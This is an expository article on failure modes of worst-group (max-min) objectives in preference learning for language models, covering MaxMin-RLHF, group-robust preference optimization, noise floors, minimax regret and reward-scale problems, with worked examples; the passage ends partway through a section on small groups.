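# Failure modes of worst-group objectives in preference learning

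## What a worst-group objective is and how a model is trained on it

Preference learning means training a model on judgments by people, called raters, about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it to a language model that has already learned to predict text, to bring its answers closer to what people want. Raters disagree, and the standard method trains the model to raise the mean score over all their judgments. A worst-group objective replaces this mean with the minimum across groups of raters. Developers group raters by a label such as country, or by clustering those who judge alike, and train one model to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. This objective is also called max-min, minimax or egalitarian.

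*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) applied worst-group objectives to language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference learning.) Both methods are meant to keep majority preferences from overriding minority ones. They differ in what they use as a group's score and in whether the model can answer different groups differently. Most problems with worst-group objectives stem from one of these two choices.

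### From comparisons to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one. To turn picks into numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

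$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward wins about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of these probabilities, which is harmless with one group but can cause problems with several.

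A reward model is a learned function that supplies the scores. For each recorded comparison, with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, training computes the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is near zero when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each prompt a distribution over responses. The last stage of training pushes the policy toward responses with high reward and charges it for drifting from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

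$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. When $\beta$ is small, this exponential is steep. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 55. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that this steepness can make small errors in the reward model grow large at this stage.

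Because the rewards determine the best policy, one can invert the formula and compute the rewards from the policy. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, uses this to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Ramesh and colleagues took this approach, while Chakraborty and colleagues trained a separate reward model first.

### What averaging does to a minority

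Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that picks response A over response B nine times in ten, and 20% come from a group that picks B nine times in ten. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a single reward model fitted to the pooled data converges on the groups' preferences weighted by their shares. Here that gives A a winning probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that began indifferent ends up favouring A by roughly 35,000 to one, so it almost never gives the answer the small group usually prefers.

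Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the mismatch. The distance between the pooled reward parameters and a group's own is at least proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the data and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. They call the result an impossibility theorem, though the impossibility is only that one reward function cannot match two conflicting sets of preferences. The scaling is more useful, since it shows that the bound is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

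*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an even starker example. One group of users wants the number −1 and the other wants 1. The model must output a single number, and its loss for each user is the distance between that number and the one the user wants. If the groups are the same size, no output has a lower average loss than 0. Once either group is larger, the output that minimises average loss moves all the way to that group's number. Hashimoto and colleagues add that badly served users tend to leave, so the next round of training data contains even fewer of them.

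The effect also appears in human data, though it is smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. For each group, they divided the satisfaction it could get from its best single mix of coffees by the satisfaction it actually got, so a score of 1 means the two are equal and higher scores are worse. A method that learned one mix for the whole population scored 1.28 on its worst-served group, while an untrained policy that picked coffees at random scored 1.12. The learned mix raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random picks did.

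A reward model can predict one group's choices better than another's even when the groups are the same size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters each and fitted one reward model to all of them. It predicted one group's choices 56.2% of the time and the other two groups' choices 40.3% and 41.2% of the time. The researchers label the groups majority and minority despite their equal size. The model's overall accuracy was also only 46.9%, which is worse than chance, so the study is weak evidence about fairness in a reward model that works.

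Averaging differs somewhat from majority rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that when a prompt has many candidate responses, an idealised Bradley-Terry reward model ranks them by Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers a given response to another random response. This tends to favour a compromise that few raters object to over a response that a narrow majority is enthusiastic about. A minority may therefore do tolerably well if its second choice is also everyone else's, but it won't if the choice is between two opposites.

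### Where the remedy comes from

The political philosopher John Rawls held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members, a rule he called the difference principle. The economist Amartya Sen analysed the corresponding rule for collective decisions, which ranks options by the lowest utility anyone gets, and Chakraborty and colleagues cite him as their inspiration. Six years before their paper, Hashimoto and colleagues applied Rawls's principle to machine learning by treating predictive accuracy as a resource to distribute. Their method needed no group labels because it trained against every distribution of users within a set distance of the observed one. Hu and colleagues in 2018 and Oren and colleagues in 2019 narrowed the target to known groups, an approach called group distributionally robust optimization. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally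 Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it work on large neural networks. In fairness research, Martinez and colleagues proposed the same criterion as minimax fairness, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, supplied algorithms with convergence proofs. They argued that the rival criterion, equal error rates, can require making predictions worse for one group with no benefit to another. By 2024 the idea had reached preference learning. Besides the two methods already named, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses an objective for the worst-off party alongside average welfare and a compromise between them. *TPO* (2026) extends the idea to cases where preferences shift inside a group. The approach is not yet routine, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which lists MaxMin-RLHF among the alternatives to pooled rewards, cautions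 that parts of this literature remain preprints rather than settled practice.

Sagawa and colleagues worked with groups of photographs, whereas preference learning involves groups of people. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the hard group was waterbirds in front of land, with 56 of 4,795 training images. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60% on that group. The correct label doesn't depend on the background, and a large enough network can label every training image correctly, so the task doesn't force a trade-off between groups. When raters choose opposite responses to the same prompt, no single answer satisfies both, so a worst-group objective has to trade off one group's preferences against another's.

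### Maximising the lowest reward

Chakraborty and colleagues state their objective in terms of rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\; F_u(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad F_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of groups, $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, and $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ would assign to the policy's responses. The penalty for drift is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group scores lowest.

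Training starts from comparisons with rater identities but no group labels, and runs in two stages. The first finds the groups and their reward models:

1. Fix the number of groups in advance and set up one reward model for each.
2. Take each rater's recorded choices and compute how probable each reward model makes them, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Assign the rater to the group whose reward model makes the choices most probable.
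3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the raters now in its group. Go back to step 2, and stop when the assignments settle.

This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a mixture when nobody knows who belongs to which part. The second stage trains the policy:

4. Let the current policy answer a batch of prompts, score the answers with every group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest average.
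5. Update the policy to raise that one group's reward, minus the penalty for drift. The update rule is proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that moves the policy in small steps. Go back to step 4.

A toy case with no penalty for drift shows what the second stage does. There is one prompt with two responses, A and B. Group 1 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and group 2 does the reverse. If the policy answers A with probability $p$, the groups score $p$ and $1-p$. If the groups have shares of 80% and 20%, the average score is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$, where group 2 scores 0. Under the worst-group objective, a policy that starts at $p = 0.8$ gives group 2 the lowest score, 0.2, so the update makes B more likely. This continues until $p$ drops below 0.5, when group 1 has the lowest score and the updates reverse. The policy hovers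 around $p = 0.5$, where both groups score 0.5.

The loop has two weaknesses. It puts all the weight on one group at a time, and it can switch groups from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each iteration, was unstable under some settings, so they replaced it with one that adjusts the group weights gradually.

The other weakness is that each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 3 to every reward in group 1's model leaves its predictions unchanged but raises $F_1$ by 3, and group 1 may no longer have the lowest score. Chakraborty and colleagues' pseudocode has no step that puts the groups on a common scale, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on accidents of reward model training. Subtracting each group's score under the starting model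 would fix the zero point, but it would not make a unit of reward mean the same thing to both groups.

### Minimising the highest loss

Ramesh and colleagues avoid reward models. Their method, group-robust preference optimization, takes the groups as known and attaches the group's label to the prompt, so that $x_g$ is prompt $x$ with the label of group $g$ added. The loss of group $g$ is the direct preference optimization loss on that group's comparisons $\mathcal{D}_g$:

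$$L_g(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}\right)\right].$$

The loss falls as the policy makes the group's preferred responses more likely, and its rejected responses less likely, than they were at the start. The zero problem disappears here. At the start, when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, every group has the same loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The objective is then

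$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{g}\, L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\, \max_{\alpha}\, \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and the group weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the group with the highest loss. Written the second way, the problem is a game. One player chooses the policy to make the weighted loss small, and an adversary chooses the weights to make it large.

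The algorithm lets both players move a little at a time. Each step draws a group with probability proportional to its amount of data, draws one of its comparisons, and computes the loss $\ell$ on it. It then multiplies that group's weight by

$$\exp\!\left(\eta_\alpha \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right),$$

where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size, $N$ the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$. After rescaling all the weights so that they again sum to 1, it moves the policy's parameters downhill on $\ell$, by an amount proportional to $\alpha_g N / N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how seldom a small group comes up in the draw. (In the published pseudocode the loss lacks its minus sign. Taken literally, that would shrink the weight of badly served groups, the opposite of what the text describes.)

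Suppose two groups are the same size, so that $N/N_g = 2$, and each starts with a weight of one half. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the step size is 0.25, one update changes the weights to 55% and 45%. After ten updates with the same losses, the weights are 88% and 12%. Because the weights depend on accumulated loss, a gap that never closes moves the higher-loss group's weight toward 1, whatever the reason for the gap, while a gap that closes soon has little effect.

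Ramesh and colleagues prove that the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approach the optimum, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is also a global one. This condition holds when only the last layer of a language model is trained. Diana and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for a game between a learner and a regulator who sets the weights, but their learner solves a full training problem every round, and the final model is a random mixture of the models from all rounds. Neither proof applies to training a whole network, so the results there have to be checked empirically.

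### One answer for everyone, or one per group

Chakraborty and colleagues aim to train "a single model" that serves everyone well. The model receives no information about which group a user belongs to, so it is a shared policy, which gives every group the same distribution of responses to a given prompt. Ramesh and colleagues add a group label to the prompt to train a group-aware policy, which can respond differently to each group. People often cite the two methods together, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

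Groups compete only when the same policy has to serve them all. In the toy case with responses A and B, the two groups' scores under a shared policy always add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses. A group-aware policy answers A to group 1 and B to group 2, and both score 1. Brodkey and colleagues use this example to show that a group-aware policy can beat any one distribution of responses shared by all groups, here by a factor of two.

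Ramesh and colleagues prove a general version, perhaps without drawing out how much it concedes. If the policy can take any form, the solution to their worst-group reward problem is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x_g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_g)\, e^{r(x_g, y)/\beta},$$

the ordinary solution with the group label added. The group weights have dropped out. The reason is simple: changing the answers to one group leaves the other groups' scores alone, so the policy that is best for each group separately is also best for the worst of them. Diana and colleagues had noted the same about prediction, where training a separate model for each group already achieves minimax error.

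Group weights can still help when the groups no longer conflict over the answer, because a real network uses one set of parameters for all the groups and learns from limited data, so training on one group can come at the expense of another. A group with few comparisons, or with preferences that the starting model fits badly, can lag behind, and extra weight can help it catch up. This conflict over training is milder than a conflict over the answer. Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

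Group-aware policies seem preferable where they can be used, but that isn't always possible. Diana and colleagues point out that the law can forbid using protected attributes as inputs, as in credit and insurance. People also belong to several groups at once. With $K$ overlapping groups there can be up to $2^K$ combinations, over a thousand for ten groups, and most would have little data. Brodkey and colleagues built their method to avoid splitting the data that way. They also observe that chatbots with user accounts already store custom instructions and memories that could reveal group membership. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a policy can respond strongly to a group label and still misrepresent the group, by exaggerating differences that its members do not report. Visitors without accounts provide no label, so the policy also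 needs a default answer that is the same for every group.

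## How the noisiest group comes to dominate training

Group-robust preference optimization gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss, on the theory that the policy is serving that group worst. But a group's loss can also be high because its raters contradict each other, or themselves, and more training does nothing about that. The loss that remains even under the best possible model is the group's noise floor. Suppose a group's raters pick response A over response B with probability $p$. The best prediction is $p$ itself, and it still has an average log loss of

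$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is the entropy of the group's choices. It is 0 for a group that always picks the same response and peaks at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for a group that splits evenly. Comparing raw losses therefore makes an inconsistent group look badly served even when the policy fits it perfectly.

### One prediction for two groups

Take a shared model that must give a single probability $q$ that a rater prefers A. Group 1 prefers A 95% of the time, and group 2 splits 50-50. Their losses are

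$$L_1(q) = -0.95\ln q - 0.05\ln(1-q), \qquad L_2(q) = -0.5\ln q - 0.5\ln(1-q),$$

and the difference $L_2 - L_1 = 0.45\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ is positive for every $q$ above 0.5. So as soon as the model leans toward A, group 2 has the higher loss, and a worst-group objective pushes $q$ back down. It comes to rest at 0.5, which is where it would have ended up if nobody had asked group 1 anything.

The noise floors here are 0.20 for group 1 and 0.69 for group 2. Subtracting each floor from its group's loss gives the group's regret, the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

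| What training minimises | $q$ | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Average loss, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Worst regret | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Moving from the average objective to the worst-group objective lowers group 2's loss by 0.11 and raises group 1's by 0.32. Minimising the worst regret gives nearly the same $q$ as the average objective here, but only because the groups have equal weight. If group 1 supplied a tenth of the data, the average objective would give $q = 0.545$, while minimising the worst regret would still give $q = 0.75$.

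The effect does not require an exactly even split. When two groups lean the same way, minimising the worse log loss sets $q$ to the less decided group's probability, so a 60-40 split in group 2 would give $q = 0.6$. When they lean opposite ways, $q$ is always 0.5, even if one group is 95% for A and the other only 51% for B.

Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 can change the policy far more than those numbers suggest. A prediction of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 3$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the policy's odds of answering A by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A prediction of 0.5 leaves the starting model unchanged, and direct preference optimization with a shared policy begins there. If all prompts were like this one, the starting model would already be optimal for the worst group.

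### When the policy knows which group it is answering

A group-aware policy can predict 0.95 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, which puts both groups at their noise floors. Fitting group 2 then no longer worsens the prediction for group 1. But the worst-group loss is still 0.69, and it stays there as long as group 1's loss is no higher, which is true for any group 1 prediction from 0.5 to just short of 1. The worst-group objective therefore allows the policy to learn group 1's preferences but doesn't reward it for doing so.

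In practice, the damage comes through the group weights. Under the update rule of Ramesh and colleagues, the weights follow accumulated raw loss, so a difference between two groups' noise floors keeps shifting weight toward the noisier group. With two equal groups at their floors, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.25, group 2's weight reaches 92% after ten updates on each group and 99% after twenty. The extra weight doesn't help group 2, because its gradients already average out to zero and individual comparisons just push the parameters back and forth. It does hurt groups that could still improve. A third group with a loss of 0.5 and a floor of 0.2 could still lower its loss by 0.3, yet it ranks below group 2 throughout training.

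It is unclear how often this happens to real language models. In simulations with groups of unequal difficulty, Ramesh and colleagues found that their method lowered the worst group's reward error as well as its loss. Reward error is the true reward a group forgoes because the learned policy picks the wrong response, so it is close to a regret. The result therefore suggests that moderate differences in noise do not necessarily ruin the method. Their experiment with survey answers from five countries is less informative on this point. For each question, they took a country's most popular option as the winner and a random other option as the loser. A country that split 51-49 thus entered the data as if it were unanimous, which removed most of the noise floor. That experiment used a squared loss, which would also have had a floor on real comparisons, equal to $p(1-p)/\beta^2$ for a pair that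 the group splits $p$ to $1-p$.

### Minimising the worst regret

The obvious repair is to subtract the floor. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed choosing the model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ that solves

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \max_{g}\; \Big[ L_g(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} L_g(f') \Big].$$

They call this minimax regret optimization. Their version covers any family of data distributions, including groups. To show that the change matters, they built a problem with two distributions and two candidate models. One distribution always yields 0.1. The other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The task is to estimate both means with one number under squared loss, and the candidates are 0.3 and 0.6.

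| Estimate | Loss, constant data | Loss, noisy data | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

An estimate of 0.3 misses both groups' means by 0.2. An estimate of 0.6 misses the noisy group's mean by 0.1 and the other group's by 0.5, yet it has the lower worst-case loss because variance adds 0.25 to the noisy group's loss under either estimate. Choosing 0.6 gives a worst regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

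Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favors worst-case loss over minimax regret. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and $0.5+\epsilon$ on one distribution, where $\epsilon$ is tiny, and losses of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on the other. Worst-case loss selects the third model. Minimax regret selects the second, because its worst regret is 0.5 and the third's is $0.5+\epsilon$. Compared with the third model, the second's loss is only $\epsilon$ lower on the first distribution but 0.5 higher on the second. They consider the third model arguably the right choice, which seems correct. Minimax regret rejects it because regret on the first distribution is measured against the first model, which nobody would deploy because it does so badly on the second. Similarly, a group whose ideal policy is unacceptable to everyone else could gain more influence over a shared policy because its regret is measured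 against that ideal.

Regret also depends on which models are available. The lowest loss in $\mathcal{F}$ equals the noise floor only if $\mathcal{F}$ contains a model that predicts the group as well as possible. If every model in $\mathcal{F}$ handles some dialect badly, its speakers will have high loss but regret near zero, and minimax regret will treat them as if they were well served.

Later work makes the case for regret quite precise when the model class is rich enough. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, showed that for squared loss, minimising the worst regret is the same as minimising the worst squared distance to the true average label for each input. For log loss, the matching quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the group's true choice probabilities to the model's. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum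 Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, point out that changing a group's noise level therefore does not change the regret solution. They also extend the guarantee to new groups whose average responses are blends of the known groups' averages, as long as the inputs follow the same distribution. If the objective is squared error instead of regret, that extension can fail when noise levels differ.

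Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, studied a learner trained on one data distribution and tested on a slightly altered one. They found that minimising worst-case loss achieves the best possible rate of regret when the alteration is small enough or the prediction errors concentrate in a few dimensions. Otherwise, its regret can exceed that rate by a factor that grows with the dimension, whereas minimax regret always achieves the rate. These conditions provide little reassurance about worst-group objectives, because they were derived by perturbing a single source of data, not by comparing groups with different noise levels.

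The main practical drawback is the need to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm does this by fitting a separate model to every group, which takes extra computation and gives poor estimates for small groups. Hastings and colleagues avoid this step by using an adversary that searches for a function of the input that correlates with the model's errors. Random noise doesn't correlate with any such function, so only systematic errors count. Their method ran faster than minimax regret optimization and performed comparably on synthetic data and a set of celebrity photographs.

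In preference learning, regret has so far not been used to compare groups of raters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises the worst regret over plausible reward models to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model it trains on, and the method did this better than the alternatives in its tests. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) does work with groups, but on general prediction problems.

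### Whether the disagreement is really noise

Subtracting the floor treats a group's internal disagreement as something no model should be trained to fix. This is right if the raters in group 2 were guessing, but wrong if half of them firmly want A and the other half firmly want B.

The usual preference data cannot show why raters are split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when raters are anonymous and must choose one of two responses, a 50-50 split fits three situations equally well: every rater answers at random, two stable factions cancel out, or nobody has a preference but all have to pick. No statistical test on such data can distinguish these better than chance.

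Asking the same rater twice helps distinguish stable disagreement from guessing. Two different raters disagree half the time in all three situations, but members of a stable faction give the same answer both times, while raters who are guessing change their answer half the time. The gap between the rate at which raters disagree with each other and the rate at which they disagree with themselves is proportional to the amount of stable disagreement. Letting raters abstain then separates indifference from guessing. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a small calibration subset, which seems affordable, but their analysis assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given her views. A rater who remembers her first answer will look more decided than she is. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

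Whether a noisy group contains factions can change which policy is fair. Suppose group 2 consists of two equal factions, one always choosing A and the other always choosing B, and the developer treats them as separate groups. Both factions have a noise floor of zero, and the prediction that minimises the worst regret moves from 0.75 back to 0.5. Minimising worst-case loss also gave 0.5, but here that prediction protects people who would otherwise lose out. The argument for regret over loss therefore depends on the grouping, and a developer who hasn't checked for factions doesn't know which case applies.

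### Rewards have no natural zero

Methods that maximise the lowest group's reward, such as Chakraborty and colleagues' method, have a related problem with a different cause. Each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero point, and shifting that zero point can reverse the policy's answer.

In the toy case of two opposed groups, group 1 scores $p$ and group 2 scores $1-p$ when the policy answers A with probability $p$, so maximizing the lower score makes the policy give each answer half the time. Adding 1 to both of group 1's rewards changes no rater's judgments, but it raises group 1's score to $p + 1$, which is never below $1-p$. The objective then depends only on group 2's score, and the policy always answers B. If the constant were added to group 2's rewards instead, the policy would always answer A.

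A noisy group can dominate this objective too, depending on its reward level. A group that splits evenly between A and B gets the same reward for both, so no policy can raise its score. If that reward is lower than every other group's, the group is always the worst off, and training can only reduce the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy doesn't move. If the reward is higher than the others', the group has no influence.

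### Is the worst-off group the most undecided one?

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) states a lemma that would make the worst-off group easy to identify. Let $\nu_u$ be the policy that ordinary training would produce for group $u$ alone, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the one whose $\nu_u$ has the highest entropy, meaning the group with the least definite preferences.

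This cannot be true for rewards on an arbitrary scale. Adding a constant to $r_u$ leaves $\nu_u$ and its entropy unchanged but moves the group's score up or down. To see what the lemma needs, write $Z_u(x)$ for the sum that turns the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_u/\beta}$ into probabilities. Group $u$'s score, including the penalty for drift, is then

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_u(x)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_u).$$

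The proof drops the first term, which is valid only if that term's average over prompts is the same for every group. The lemma therefore requires an unstated normalisation, such as shifting each group's rewards so that $Z_u(x) = 1$ on every prompt.

Making the first term equal across groups is still not enough for the lemma to hold. The worst-off group is then the one whose ideal policy is furthest from the actual policy $\pi$, which depends on the average of $-\ln \nu_u$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The proof replaces this average with the entropy of $\nu_u$, which averages the same quantity over responses drawn from $\nu_u$ itself, and the two can differ a great deal. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model gives with equal probability, and three groups whose ideal policies answer A 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. After normalisation, the max-min policy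 answers A half the time. The third group has the highest entropy, so by the lemma it should be the worst off, but it gets exactly the policy it wants. The other two groups each score $0.51\beta$ lower.

With only two groups, the normalised lemma holds trivially. If the policy can take any form, the max-min solution leaves both groups equally badly off, so either counts as the worst.

Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to estimate how much data it takes to identify the worst-off group, so their estimate has the same gap. Their experiments compare trained policies directly and do not depend on the lemma. Something like the lemma does hold for raw loss, so the idea accurately describes how worst-group loss goes wrong. Once a group-aware model has reduced every group's loss to its noise floor, the group with the highest loss is by definition the one with the highest-entropy choices.

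### Putting groups on a common scale

Developers can remove the arbitrary constant by choosing a zero point for each group, but several choices look reasonable and lead to different policies. Suppose group 1 picks A over B 95% of the time and group 2 picks B over A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.41. The table shows how often the max-min policy answers A under four choices of zero point, with no penalty for drift.

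| Convention | Group 1's rewards for A, B | Group 2's rewards for A, B | Policy answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response scores 0 | 2.94, 0 | 0, 0.41 | 12% |
| Average of the two scores 0 | 1.47, −1.47 | −0.20, 0.20 | 50% |
| Best response scores 0 | 0, −2.94 | −0.41, 0 | 88% |
| Worst scores 0, best scores 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% |

The first three rows describe the raters' choices equally well. Setting the best response's reward to zero amounts to minimising the worst regret in reward, and here it favours the group with the more consistent preference. The evenly split group never receives any weight under this choice, because its regret is zero under every policy.

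Subtracting the starting model's score would amount to averaging the two responses if that model were indifferent between them. Starting models usually aren't, so the subtraction measures how much each group has gained from training. A group that the starting model already served almost perfectly has little left to gain, so it can stay at the bottom of the ranking while other groups are far worse off in absolute terms. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, found a similar problem when predicting treatment effects across study sites. They preferred regret to scoring a model relative to a baseline, which made the result sensitive to the choice of baseline, and to scoring raw loss, which overfitted to the noisier populations.

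Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 fixes both the zero and the unit. This assumes that the distance between the best and worst response matters equally to every group. It also makes the outcome depend on responses that the policy never gives. Suppose there is also a response C that group 1 rates as far below B as B is below A, and that group 2 rates the same as A. Group 1's rescaled rewards for A and B become 1 and 0.5, while group 2's stay at 0 and 1. The policy now answers A a third of the time instead of half, even though it never answers C.

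The comparisons do not record how much people care, so no convention can recover it. A reward gap of 2.94 means that a group chooses consistently. Its members might all share a slight preference, while some people in the 60-40 group might care a lot about the choice. The egalitarian rule that Sen analysed assumes that someone can say which of two people is worse off. A developer who applies the rule to learned rewards has to get that judgment elsewhere, for instance by asking raters how much each choice matters to them.

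A group-aware policy depends much less on the zero point and unit chosen for each group. Changing a group's zero point does not change which policy is best for that group, and changing its unit changes only how far the policy should move from the starting model. These choices then mainly affect how much training effort goes to each group, whereas under a shared policy they can determine which group's preferred answer everyone gets.

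## What goes wrong when the worst-off group is small

Small groups cause problems that more data would fix, unlike a noise floor, which stays the same however many comparisons a group supplies. With only a few dozen comparisons from a group, a developer can easily misidentify the worst-off group. Single comparisons can skew training, and the model can memorise the group's judgments without learning its preferences. Small groups are an important case because worst-group objectives exist largely to protect minorities.

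### Picking the wrong group

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 70% of a large group's choices and 73% of a small group's, so the large group is worse served. The developer doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from 10,000 comparisons by the large group and 50 by the small one. If $n$ independent comparisons are used to estimate a true accuracy of $p$, the estimate has a standard error of

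$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose true accuracy is 70% for a large group and 73% for a small group with 50 comparisons. The standard error of measured accuracy is 0.5 percentage points for the large group and 6.3 for the small one, so the small group will have the lower measured accuracy about 32% of the time. With 500 comparisons, this would happen about 7% of the time. If the small group's true accuracy were instead 67%, it would have the higher measured accuracy about a third of the time, and a worst-group objective would then prioritize the large group over the group it was meant to help.

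False alarms are more likely when there are many small groups, because the lowest estimate is often low by chance. With ten small groups, each with 50 comparisons and a true accuracy of 73%, at least one will look worse than the large group about 98% of the time. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be around 63%, so it will look to the developer as if the model serves one group badly when it doesn't.

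The worst-off group can differ between training and held-out data even when the dataset is much larger. Diana and colleagues tested their minimax method on 50,790 network connections grouped by protocol. TCP had the highest error on the training data, at 0.22%, but ICMP had the highest on the held-out data, at 0.29%. The difference hardly mattered here because both groups had tiny errors.

In the accuracy example, halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the data needed to tell them apart. For max-min training, Mukherjee and colleagues derive an increase of about sixteen times. However, they define the gap as a difference in entropy, and their derivation relies on their faulty lemma.

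### When one comparison counts 201 times

Group-robust preference optimization scales each comparison's effect by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from that comparison's group. If 50 of 10,050 comparisons come from the small group, one of them comes up about every 201 steps, and its effect is multiplied by 201. The low frequency and the extra weight balance out over a long run, but the small group still influences training through infrequent, large updates.

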